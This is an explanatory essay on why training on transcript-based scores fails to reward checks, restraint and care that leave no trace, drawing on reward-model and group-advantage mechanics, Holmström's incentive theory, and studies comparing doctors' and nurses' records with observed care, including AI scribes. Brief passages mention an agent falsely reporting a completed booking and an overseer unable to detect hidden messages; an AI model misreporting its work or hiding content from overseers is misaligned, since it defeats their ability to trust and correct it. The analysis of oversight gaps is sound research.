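# Rewarding behaviour that leaves no trace in the transcript an evaluator sees

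## What an evaluator sees and what it misses

Language models are programs that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and so do agents, which carry out tasks by searching the web, editing files or operating other software. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rated ones more likely.

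Evaluators usually base the rating on a written record of the attempt, which can omit much of what made the work good. An assistant that rechecks a sum and finds it correct gives the same answer as one that never rechecked. If the rating depends only on the answer, both get the same rating, and training does nothing to encourage the recheck. If the recheck takes time and slow answers score lower, training discourages it. Managers knew about this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. The title of Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describes it, and the paper studies why most companies gain so little from new techniques for improving their operations.

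### How training on scores works

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, its reasoning and its calls to other software. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. Evaluators often receive only part of the complete record, sometimes just the final answer, and for scoring purposes that part is the transcript.

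An evaluator is the person or system that scores a model's outputs. Human raters cost money, and their numerical scores are inconsistent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers therefore show a rater two outputs for the same request and ask which is better.

A reward model replaces the raters during most of the training. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, and developers train it on the raters' choices. This training usually minimises −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the request, y is the response the rater preferred, y′ is the other response, r is the reward model's number, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is 0.69 if both responses get the same number and 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that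 reward models do much the same job as the automatic metrics researchers had long used to grade translations and summaries, which also take generated content and return a goodness score. The input does not include how the content was produced, unless the content itself includes that information.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on raters' comparisons, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Researchers introduced the method in 2017 for game playing and robotics. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT brought it to production scale, with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point.

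A grader is a language model or a program that scores a transcript against instructions. For a coding task, it can be a program that runs the software's tests. For a customer-service task, it can be a language model that confirms or denies each statement on a list, such as Anthropic's example "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration".

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of how scores change an agent that operates everyday apps by writing code. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and a separate language model grades each one. To calculate an attempt's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two of the six attempts score 1 and four score 0. The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each success has an advantage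 of about +1.4 and each failure about −0.7. Training then makes every token of a successful attempt a little more likely in its context, and every token of a failure a little less likely. Over many rounds, this changes the agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing an action in each situation.

The plain version of the algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same credit. A careful step therefore becomes less likely if the attempt failed for some other reason, and a careless step becomes more likely if the attempt succeeded by luck. Gandhi and colleagues reduce this problem by having the grader cite the steps behind each verdict and moving the credit to those steps. An uncited step gets the average quality score of the cited steps, so care that the grader overlooks earns no extra credit.

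### Attentiveness, restraint and care

Attentiveness means noticing what matters, including what nobody pointed out. Restraint means not doing something that was possible and tempting but not called for. Care means making an effort for the good of the person served, whether or not anyone will see it. All three words describe conduct, with no claim about feelings.

Developers want these qualities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires an agent to stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if an action outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest. Within the scope, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. These include deleting files and even producing text, which can use up the user's time and money. Extra checking can therefore have side effects of its own, even by the standard of a developer that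 asks for caution.

### How good work goes unrecorded

A trace of a behaviour is anything in the transcript that would differ if the behaviour had not occurred. Good behaviour can leave no trace, or one that an evaluator cannot read, in four ways.

The behaviour may happen outside the record. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* gives the example of a teacher whose school can compare pupils' test scores from year to year but can hardly measure their love of learning. A talk in the corridor that gets a child reading doesn't appear in the scores. With AI agents, what the evaluator can see is partly a design decision. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines its evaluator as a function of the transcript's text, without access to the environment where the agent worked, because consulting the true result can be expensive, slow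 or, in a live system, destructive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a grading agent with more access. For some coding tasks, it enters the environment of each attempt and uses the code, the results of running it and the transcript as evidence.

Records can also include actions the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) compared a public archive of agents' work on airline tasks with the raw logs, and found the grader's actions listed among the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the complete correct sequence was attributed to it.

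Good behaviour may also consist of not acting. Suppose a house-sitter notices a diary on the desk and leaves it shut. The owner comes home to the same desk she would have found if he had never noticed the diary. She can catch a sitter who leaves it lying open, just as an evaluator can catch many violations by reading a full transcript. But she cannot tell a sitter who respects her privacy from one who would have read the diary if he had spotted it. An evaluator has the same difficulty with an agent that leaves alone a file it could have deleted.

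Sometimes a behaviour's effects appear only after the transcript ends. A roofer seals a joint that would otherwise leak in its third winter, but the customer inspects the roof and pays in July, before the seal has made any difference. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) concludes that if valuable information comes in late, the best incentive pay will depend on it. He thinks companies in the 1990s let executives cash in their stock options far too soon. Similarly, a rater who scores a piece of advice the moment it appears does so before its effects are known.

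The remaining case is a check that finds no problem. If an agent opens a calendar to rule out a clash and finds none, the user gets the same result as if it had never checked. If the transcript lists every step, the check appears, but only as a step after which nothing changed. In their instructions for writing grading criteria, Gandhi and colleagues list "an unverified result" among the subtle shortfalls to look for, and under wasted effort they ask whether the agent fetched information it never used. The calendar check could therefore count in the agent's favour, because it verified the result, or against it, because on a strict reading the agent never used what it fetched.

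### Identical transcripts, identical scores

If an evaluator scores only the transcript, a careful run and a careless run that produce the same transcript get the same score. A more expert rater or a longer list of criteria doesn't change this, because the difference between the runs isn't in the transcript. A language model used as a grader may give the same text different scores on two readings, but this noise favours neither run.

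*Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an overseer that wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but cannot detect such messages. The overseer has to give all the cat pictures the same score, so it either fails to reward the clean ones or also rewards those with hidden messages.

In group-based training, if all six attempts at a task get the same score, none differs from the average, so every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a complete loss of the training signal. A careful run does worse than this if care made it longer or slower and the evaluator prefers short, fast runs, because the difference then shows in the transcript and lowers the run's score.

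Economists reached a similar result for employment. In Holmström's basic model, an employer cannot observe a worker's effort, only a result that depends partly on luck. The best contract varies pay with the result only to the extent that the result is evidence about effort, so a result that is equally probable under high and low effort brings neither a bonus nor a penalty. The informativeness principle follows from this. It states that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries additional information about what the worker did. Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance where precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it causes. After a break-in, the insured person should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large, because the amount of damage is not evidence about the precautions. By the same test, a longer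 transcript helps an evaluator only if the added lines depend on whether the agent took care.

Rewarding the visible part of a job also affects the rest. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, which Holmström wrote with Paul Milgrom, deals mainly with workers whose burden depends on the total attention they give to all their tasks. For these workers, raising the pay for one task draws some attention away from the others.

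The argument about identical transcripts applies only to single runs, but a policy produces many. A policy's average score is the sum, over all possible transcripts, of each transcript's score times the probability that the policy produces it. Two policies are guaranteed the same average under every scoring rule only if they produce each transcript equally often. A cook who tastes the soup and one who doesn't will serve the same soup on most evenings, but over a year the one who doesn't will serve more oversalted bowls. Training that averages over many runs can pick up such a difference if it raises the average score by more than taking care lowers it.

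### An example with invented numbers

In this example with made-up figures, an agent can check its work before handing it in. A problem occurs in 1 run in 50, and a check always catches it. Checking lowers the reward by 0.02 because it makes the run longer. A missed problem lowers the reward by 0.5 when it shows in the transcript.

Suppose first that the trouble always shows in the transcript. Checking then avoids a deduction of 0.5 in one run out of 50, an average gain of 0.01 per run, but the delay lowers the score by 0.02 in every run, so training removes the check. That is the right result if 0.5 and 0.02 fairly measure the harm and the delay. But if the trouble is a customer's lost data and 0.5 is simply the largest deduction the evaluator can make, training has removed a valuable check.

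The evaluator can change the result by planting problems in the runs. If 1 run in 5 contains a problem, checking gains 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10 per run and loses the same 0.02 as before, so the behaviour persists. The break-even point is 1 run in 25. Planting can also go too far. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its own team wrote tests both for when the agent should search and for when it shouldn't.

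These sums assume that training follows the average reward. An algorithm that divides by the spread within each group can give a different result. Suppose that either all six attempts at a task meet trouble or none does, that three of the six check, and that the attempts differ in no other way. The checkers score 0.02 below the others in a trouble-free group and 0.48 above them in a troubled one. Dividing by the spread turns these gaps into advantages of −1 and +1, which no longer reflect the size of the harm, so training would discourage checking even if 1 task in 5 had trouble. Real attempts differ in many other ways, which widens the spread in trouble-free groups and shrinks the penalty for checking there, so the distortion is usually milder.

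If missed trouble never shows in the transcript, checking gains nothing and loses 0.02. This is true however often trouble occurs and however much it harms the user. Planting more of this hidden trouble does not change the result.

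## Doctors' and nurses' records compared with the care given

A patient's medical record, or chart, is a transcript written by the person under evaluation. Doctors and nurses write it mainly so that colleagues can continue the treatment, but payers also use it to set fees, and health services use it to judge the quality of care. Researchers have measured how charts differ from the care given by placing an observer, an audio recorder or an actor posing as a patient in the consulting room. They have found that charts list examinations that no observer saw and leave out advice and comfort that patients received.

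### Entries without an examination

The review of systems is a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body, such as the skin or the digestive system. A doctor treating a sore knee may use it to ask about coughs and headaches. The physical examination also goes system by system. In 1995 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the large public health insurance programmes, began tying payment to what doctors documented. Electronic records later made it easy to fill the review and examination sections of a note with ready-made text.

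Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, checked doctors' electronic notes against direct observation. Between 2016 and 2018 they followed emergency doctors who were licensed but still in specialist training at two US teaching hospitals. Observers shadowed one doctor at a time for 4 to 8 hours, marked each examination on a standard form and recorded the conversations on audio. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, and all twelve had scored above 97% on a video test. The doctors thought they were in a time-and-motion study of how they questioned and examined patients. The researchers revealed the real purpose only afterwards, because the doctors might have written their notes differently if they had known someone was checking them.

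The counting rules favoured the doctors. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers chose the one that gave the highest count for the conversation and the lowest count for the note. They also left out examination entries such as "respirations unlabored", which a doctor can write without doing anything an observer could see.

The final data covered 9 doctors and 180 visits, with a median length of 6.6 minutes. For the review of systems, the notes listed 1,961 systems, and the recordings confirmed 755 of them (38.5%). For the physical examination, the notes listed 1,429 systems with content that an observer could verify, and observers confirmed 760 of them (53.2%).

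A stock sentence accounts for much of the gap between notes and recordings in the review of systems. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers read as a claim to have covered all 14. The median number of systems discussed in the recordings of those visits was 5. Even excluding that sentence, the recordings confirmed only 707 of the 1,304 systems that doctors had listed directly (54.2%).

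The examination entries that no observer confirmed were concentrated among the kinds of examination that mattered least. For each kind, the table gives the number of unconfirmed entries out of the total.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal, genital or urinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat symptoms | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
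| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, genital or urinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient came in with stomach pain, the doctor nearly always examined the abdomen before recording it as normal. The same note often described ears and a throat that the doctor had apparently not examined. These doctors seem to have chosen sensibly what to examine, but a reader couldn't tell from their notes what they had chosen. Some of the numbers are small, and Berdahl and colleagues point out that no earlier work had validated this way of sorting entries by relevance.

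Payment is a plausible reason for the padding. If a fee depends on how many systems a note lists, an ear examination counts as much as an abdominal one, and a template can add it with one click. Berdahl and colleagues recommend that payers consider removing the financial incentive for long notes, but their study did not test this explanation and collected no billing data. They chose two hospitals to see whether different billing pressures produced different amounts of padding, but each doctor behaved much the same at both. They also could not separate the effect of payment from that of templates, checkboxes and copied text, which can fill a note with normal findings whether or not anyone pays for them.

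Twelve doctors took part at first, but three withdrew, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose. Their withdrawal removed a quarter of the 240 observed visits. If those three wrote the least accurate notes, the published figures overstate how accurate the notes were. The student observers may also have made the notes look less accurate than they were, because they may have missed examinations that only a doctor would notice and could not see contacts with patients that took place while they were elsewhere. Doctors may have examined patients more than usual because an observer was present. All nine remaining doctors came from a single training programme, so the percentages may not apply to experienced doctors or other hospitals.

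CMS wrote in 2017 that its guidelines were potentially outdated, especially the requirements for the history and physical examination, and then announced new documentation requirements for outpatient office visits from 2021. Berdahl and colleagues made their observations in emergency departments and finished in 2018, so their figures are at best a rough baseline for judging that reform. Note length would be a poor measure of the reform's success, because a shorter note may contain less padding or omit more of what the doctor did, and only someone who knows what happened during the visit can tell which.

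### Actors who report on the visit

A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same case to different clinicians, often unannounced. After the visit, the actor fills in a checklist of what the doctor asked, examined and advised. Researchers then score the chart from that visit against the same checklist. Every doctor sees the same case, so none scores lower because of harder patients.

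The method works if the actors are consistent and the doctors don't recognise them. In *Using Standardized Patients to Measure Quality* (2000), Glassman, Luck and colleagues sent 22 actors to 20 doctors and reported a detection rate of 3%. For seven of the eight cases, results did not vary between actors. The main logistical difficulty was getting actors into doctors' offices undetected.

Doctors' scores based on their charts have been well below their scores based on reports from actors who posed as patients. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) describes 160 visits to 20 doctors at two clinics for US military veterans. The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria for good care according to the actors, and 65.6% according to the charts. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) reports scores of 68% from the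 actors and 54% from the charts. *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* (2000) reports lower scores from the charts than from the actors on all seven items of preventive care, such as asking about smoking or exercise.

These three papers appear to draw on the same 160 visits, scored in different ways, so they count as one body of evidence. A later, larger study by Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar result among 116 doctors at two veterans' hospitals and two private medical centres. The doctors scored 73% on the actors' reports and 63% on the charts. The gap held for simple and complicated cases and at every level of training.

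Peabody and colleagues also gave doctors vignettes, in which the doctor works through the same case on a computer. Vignette scores averaged 68%, closer to the actors' figure than the chart scores were, so doctors' answers about an imaginary patient were a better guide to their average practice than their charts. But doctors answering a vignette know they are being tested, so vignettes measure their ability more directly than their everyday practice.

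Some of the charts' omissions concerned the patient's condition. In the 2004 study, half of the cases had a second condition, either high blood pressure or high cholesterol. In a companion study, charts correctly noted secondary diagnoses in only 27% of cases, according to the UCSF news release *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

The average gap between charts and actors' reports understates how often charts are wrong, because false entries cancel some of the omissions. In the study by Luck and colleagues, doctors performed 68 of every 100 necessary actions. The charts contained 70% of the actions that the actors reported, or about 48, and 19% of those that the actors did not report, or about 6 of the remaining 32. The total of 54 matches the average chart score. The charts were only 14 points too low overall, but they were wrong about 26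 actions in 100, with 20 omissions and 6 false entries.

An evaluator who added 14 points to every chart score would get the average right but still misjudge individual doctors. A thorough doctor who writes little can get the same chart score as a less thorough one who writes a lot. If a clinic rewards the score, both can raise it by writing more, without changing how they treat patients.

Charts seem to be even weaker evidence of restraint. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) also reports Luck's results for unnecessary care. When the actors reported that the doctor had not taken an unnecessary action, the charts listed it anyway 36% of the time. Some of these actions may have been real, since a doctor can order a needless test after the patient has gone, and an actor would not see it. But a manager who wanted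 to reward doctors for holding back would have trouble identifying them from either the charts or the actors' reports.

The actors' checklists are also imperfect. An actor works from memory and can report only what happens in front of her. Only one of the 15 reports in the review by Hrisos and colleagues had tested how much its direct method of observation could detect. That method, video, captured a median of 48% of the content of a consultation, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the action. A checklist written in advance also covers only what its designers expected, so a study needs a different design to test whether a doctor picks up an unexpected hint about the patient's life.

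### Advice and conversation

Hrisos and colleagues found that charts recorded physical examinations, blood pressure checks, laboratory tests and screening more reliably than counselling. A 1994 study of general practitioners in Nottinghamshire, England, compared 516 charts with audio recordings. The charts recorded 83% of the blood pressure checks, but only 31% of the advice on smoking and 29% of the counselling about alcohol. In a study of 138 family doctors in Ohio, the share recorded ranged from 8% for advice on diet to 92% for laboratory tests.

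A blood pressure check produces a number that the next doctor will want, and a laboratory test produces an order and a result, but advice leaves no record unless the doctor writes it down. The English doctors almost never wrote down advice they had not given. When the recording contained no discussion of smoking, the chart had no entry for it 99% of the time, and for alcohol the figure was 100%.

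Errors in recording counselling were nearly all omissions, whereas emergency doctors in the United States listed far more examinations than observers could confirm. Payment rules and note templates could explain the difference, but the studies also differ in country, decade and branch of medicine, and none changed the payment rule while keeping everything else the same.

Patients remember much of what charts omit. In the Nottinghamshire study, they reported 74% of the smoking advice, 75% of the alcohol counselling and all of the blood pressure checks. But they also reported conversations that had not taken place. According to the recordings, only about half of the patients who said they had received smoking advice had actually received it. Of the patients who had not received it, 94% correctly said so. But most consultations did not include such advice, so the remaining 6% produced about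 as many false reports as there were true ones.

The review covers research up to 2004, mostly from primary care in the United States. Hrisos and colleagues judged that only 4 of the 15 reports used appropriate statistics. A more recent study suggests that electronic records have not removed the gap. Prater, Sanchez and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Health Record Documentation Patterns of Recorded Primary Care Visits*, transcribed ten visits by patients with several long-term illnesses and looked for each topic in the notes. The clinicians had recorded 66 of 73 topics about long-term conditions, but only 11 of 36 about the patients' social and emotional lives.

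These remarks were serious. In the recordings, one patient described lying in bed crying for five or six hours, and another expected to lose health insurance. Over the ten visits, the clinicians spent 58 minutes on social and emotional topics, compared with 35 minutes on new medical problems. Ten visits are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a clinician can give a subject time and attention and still leave it out of the record. Someone reading only the notes would conclude that the conversation had hardly touched on it.

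### Nurses' shorthand

Much of nursing consists of watching, comforting and staying with people, and the notes on this work can be very short. For *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit*, Al‐Shamaly (2021) spent six months in 2014 with 35 nurses in a private Australian hospital. She observed them for 1,632 hours, interviewed them and read their notes. The notes either described nursing care very briefly or used general phrases such as "all care attended to".

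One nurse explained what the phrases meant. "All care attended to" covered physical tasks such as cleaning the patient's mouth and eyes. "Psychological support given" meant that the nurse had sat down, listened and helped the patient to feel comfortable. If a colleague wrote that a patient needed "tender loving care", other nurses would understand that the patient was fragile and distressed. People who know the ward can understand this shorthand, but an outside evaluator can't tell from it how long the nurse stayed or whether the care helped. A nurse who had hardly stopped at the bedside could write the same words.

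The nurses gave several reasons for writing so little. They had learned in training to record objective, measurable facts, and some thought they could not prove that personal contact improved anyone's health. One said that nurses take listening and hand-holding for granted as part of the job. Another thought a full account would be useful, but expected that no colleague would read it and did not want to spend time "documenting the care instead of delivering it". A nurse who had trained in the Philippines, however, wrote everything down because she understood the unit's rules to mean that anything unrecorded counted as not done.

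A chart can record the effects of comforting a patient without recording the comforting itself. Al‐Shamaly watched a nurse take the hand of a patient who was fidgeting with his tube and talk to him. The nurse said that the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had gone down. This is one anecdote, and a patient may calm down for other reasons. But if the readings go into the chart and the hand-holding does not, an evaluator sees an improvement without an obvious cause and has no reason to credit the nurse.

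Newer electronic systems have not solved the problem. Krel and Vrbnjak (2025), in *Caring for Patients and Technological Competency*, interviewed 11 nurses at four Slovenian hospitals and summed up their accounts as "losing caring in technology-focused documentation". The records concentrated on physical needs and omitted psychological, social and spiritual ones. Seven of the nurses worked in hospitals still testing the system, where staff had to record everything both on paper and on the computer. One nurse, however, liked entering information at the bedside because she could keep talking to the patient. The study collected nurses' opinions and did not compare the records with observed care.

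Entries about watching over patients can be very common in a record that has a place for them. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, examined 131,822 entries about 1,082 gallbladder patients at a Korean hospital. They matched 93,423 entries (71%) to a list of 16 ways nurses watch over patients. Monitoring vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, accounted for 33,843 entries.

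Nurses' judgements about how to monitor patients appeared much less often in the notes. Only three entries showed a nurse deciding how often to check a patient, and 209 showed a nurse telling a doctor about a problem. The low counts may partly reflect the method, because the researchers assigned each entry to a single activity even if it fitted several. They also had no observer on the ward, so they could not say how often nurses made such decisions without recording them. Still, deciding to check a patient every ten minutes instead of every hour is a clear case of attentiveness, and nurses recorded the readings in these notes far more often than the decision to take them.

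### The dispute over listing invisible work

The Nursing Interventions Classification is a standard catalogue that names and defines each kind of nursing work. One entry is surveillance, which it defines as the purposeful and continuous collection, interpretation and synthesis of patient data to support clinical decisions. Under this entry, a nurse who watches a patient all night and finds nothing wrong has carried out a recognised task, though she might otherwise seem to have done nothing.

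The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss described the risks and benefits of this kind of listing in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), an article on visible and invisible work. Making work visible can bring workers legitimacy and rescue them from obscurity, but it can also open them to surveillance by managers, add to their reporting and turn a flexible activity into a fixed item on a list.

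The first argument for listing more of nurses' work in the record concerns money and staffing. If a hospital decides how many nurses a ward needs by counting recorded tasks, ten unrecorded minutes spent calming a family look like idle time. Kim and colleagues argue that analysing nursing notes can help hospitals assign staff and support the development of fees for nursing. In *An integrative review to identify how nurses practicing in inpatient specialist palliative care...*, Moran, Bailey and Doody (2021) examined seven studies of nurses who look after dying patients and described the nurses' values as "seen but not heard". They want nurses to document and audit how they put those values into practice.

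A nurse in the Canary Islands told Company-Sancho, Rich-Ruiz and colleagues (*Areas for Improvement and Barriers Identified*, 2024) that the system recorded all her technical procedures but none of the time she spent reassuring families. Both nurses and patients wanted quality measures to include emotional work.

The main practical objection comes from the same interviews. Another nurse said that she does more in a working day than she can enter in the 30 minutes available for recording, and that the computer system also takes up time. A longer list of things to record would take up more of the time that nurses want credit for spending with patients. In one model of RLHF, this trade-off is called overjustification, which means giving up something of real value to make good work look good to the evaluator.

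Records can also be used against the people who write them. Australian nurses told Al‐Shamaly that their notes were legal documents and that they had to be careful what they wrote. Some welcomed this, because a clear note can protect a nurse if a family later complains. But a nurse who writes with a lawsuit in mind has a reason to choose safe phrases, which give an evaluator the least information.

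The dispute depends largely on whether entries would still match the care given once a payer or manager rewarded them. Observers could confirm only about half of the examinations recorded in the emergency doctors' notes, and an examination is easier to verify than a comforting conversation. If hospitals paid for each "psychological support given", the phrase would probably become more common whether or not the support did. The Korean data contain 33,666 entries about how patients and families were coping, almost as many as about vital signs, but the notes alone cannot show how much conversation each entry reflects.

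Listing is easier to defend when it gives nurses a common vocabulary and helps them argue for more staff than when it determines an individual's pay. Patients and relatives can supply evidence about individual care that doesn't depend on the nurse's own entry. One woman in the Canary Islands study told the researchers that she had called the hospital every day during the COVID-19 pandemic without being allowed to speak to her elderly mother, until a nurse arranged a video call. But relatives' memories, like those of the patients in Nottinghamshire, would need checking before anyone based a score on them.

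### AI tools that write the notes

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note from it. In principle, this could reduce both omissions and false entries. Time pressure from a waiting patient would not cause the software to leave out a talk about smoking, and a note drawn only from the conversation would not list 14 body systems as reviewed when the doctor had asked about 5.

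The study by Berdahl and colleagues offers some evidence on whether a separate writer reduces padding. Nearly all the visits at one of its hospitals had a scribe, and none at the other did. Observation confirmed 36.7% of the review-of-systems entries with a scribe and 40.1% without. For examination entries, the figures were 53.6% and 52.8%. Padding was therefore about as common in notes that a scribe had helped to write as in those written without one.

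AI scribes' results depend heavily on what researchers compare them with. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI tools and 18 people wrote notes on the same five recorded primary care visits, in which trained actors played the patients. Some recordings had strong accents, background noise or speech through a mask. Thirty raters scored the notes, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026). The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

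A small trial in real outpatient clinics found the opposite for overall quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with each pair written by a clinician and an AI scribe for the same appointment. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), though 18 pairs are too few to settle anything about accuracy. The two studies may not conflict, because the human notes in the veterans' study may have been unusually good. A clinician who writes a note from a recording for a study has fewer distractions than one who writes it between appointments.

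AI scribes still leave things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found at least one omission by each of the six products it tested. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study of one medical group, found that omissions and invented content were infrequent, but the clinicians audited their own notes. It cites other research in which omissions were the most common error.

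One cause of omissions is that a scribe working from sound alone misses details that are visible but not spoken. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines, where much of the detail is printed on the packet. With video, the scribe got 98% of 2,160 details right and omitted 10. With sound alone, it got 81% right and omitted 358. Video reduced false entries much less, from roughly 50 (a figure implied by the published percentages) to 36, so most of the errors that remained with video were false entries.

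Audio tools find it especially difficult to capture care given in silence, such as a doctor pressing on a patient's abdomen or a nurse holding a hand. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on the risks of AI scribes, warns that the scribes miss body language and visible distress, and that they sometimes document examinations that never took place. Berdahl and colleagues found errors like the second in doctors' notes, though the cause was different. Researchers would need an observer in the room to find out whether AI scribes have made such errors more or less common, because a recording of the conversation rarely shows whether an examination happened.

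Hospitals and developers now also use language models as a second evaluator to grade AI-written notes, and these models have their own weaknesses. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they are good at spotting false statements, and the usual tests of clinical graders focus on these. One such test, MEDEC, replaces correct content with incorrect content and includes no omissions. A grader can do well on it and still be poor at noticing omissions, which are the more common error in practice.

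Doctors' notes are a poor reference for finding omissions. The same study checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the visits and found 7 to 11 material discrepancies in each. If a developer scores an AI scribe by how closely it matches the doctor's note, the scribe can score lower for including something the doctor discussed but forgot to write down. Training on that score would teach the scribe to reproduce the doctor's omissions.

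Building a test for omissions from scratch is also hard. When the researchers tried to delete facts completely from notes, 44% of their attempts failed verification. Grading notes by flagging any apparent gap doesn't solve the problem either, since one such rule flagged 98.7% of notes with nothing missing. The score behind that rule was still the best signal of omissions that the study measured, so it could help rank notes for a human to check, but it is unsuitable as a pass mark.

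## Actors posing as patients to test doctors' attention

The actors in the studies of medical charts filled in checklists of what any doctor should do for a given complaint. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues used actors to test whether doctors would notice a passing remark about a patient's life and change the treatment because of it.

### Correct treatment for the wrong problem

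Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, gives the example of Ms. Davis, whose diabetes has got out of control. Her doctor raises her insulin dose, refers her for dietary advice and arranges an eye examination. A quality audit checks the doctor's note, which meets the standard of care. At the next visit her blood sugar is even higher, and a different doctor asks why she is having trouble. Her partner of 30 years has had a stroke. She is depressed, spends her days looking after her partner and often misses her medicine. The second doctor offers respite care, an antidepressant and counselling, and her diabetes begins to improve.

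The first doctor made a contextual error, meaning a plan that fits the disease and the research evidence but is likely to fail because it ignores something in the patient's life. Weiner describes four steps for avoiding such errors. The doctor notices a clue, such as a missed appointment or a remark about losing a job, and asks about it. The doctor then finds out whether the clue reflects a real difficulty and, if so, adapts the plan.

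An auditor who reads only the first doctor's chart sees high blood sugar treated with a higher dose of insulin, as the guideline recommends. The second doctor's chart would probably mention the stroke, so attentive care can leave a trace. But the auditor can't infer inattention from a missing entry, because charts of patients without family troubles don't have one either.

Language models make similar mistakes. They neglected the patient's circumstances more often than they got facts wrong in both *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, and *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025).

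### Four cases, each in four versions

In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues, 2010), eight actors made 399 visits to 111 internists (specialists in adult medicine) at 14 practices in and around Chicago and Milwaukee. Each doctor saw up to four actors, having agreed to see some but not knowing which patients they were. The researchers recorded the visits and obtained the doctors' notes.

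Each of the four cases contained a medical hint and a personal one. In one case, a middle-aged man with worsening asthma, who used an expensive brand-name inhaler, remarked, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." The actors gave both hints in every version of a case, and only their answers to the doctor's follow-up questions differed.

| Version | Cause of the asthma patient's symptoms | Right plan for him | Error-free plans, all four cases |
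|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | His treatment is too weak | Raise the dose or add another drug | 73% |
| Medical complication | Acid reflux | Treat the reflux | 38% |
| Personal complication | He cannot afford the inhaler and does not use it daily | Prescribe a cheaper generic inhaler | 22% |
| Both complications | Reflux and cost | Deal with both | 9% |

In the UIC podcast *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner explains that in the simple version, a doctor who asked about the job learned that the patient was on his wife's insurance. The remark was then a false alarm, so a doctor couldn't do well across the versions by treating every mention of a lost job as a money problem.

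The doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the personal ones. Asking was usually necessary for an error-free plan, but it wasn't enough. In another case, a woman wanted a hip operation so that she could take care of her son, who was dying of muscular dystrophy. She was his only carer, and nobody had told her that she would be unable to look after him for weeks afterwards. Amy Binns-Calvey, who played her 40 to 50 times, recalls the visits in An Arm and Leg's *An actor walks into a doctor’s office*, a podcast episode recorded more than a decade later. She remembers only two or three doctors who suggested that she might not want the operation and referred her to social workers. Several others learned about the son and still recommended it. One asked about him, heard that he was dying, and then asked about high blood pressure in the family.

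The doctors who handled the personal complications correctly did not have longer visits on average, which suggests that lack of time doesn't explain why other doctors failed to. Weiner thinks that the extra questions take time early in a visit but save about as much later, because the doctor doesn't have to discuss treatment the patient doesn't need.

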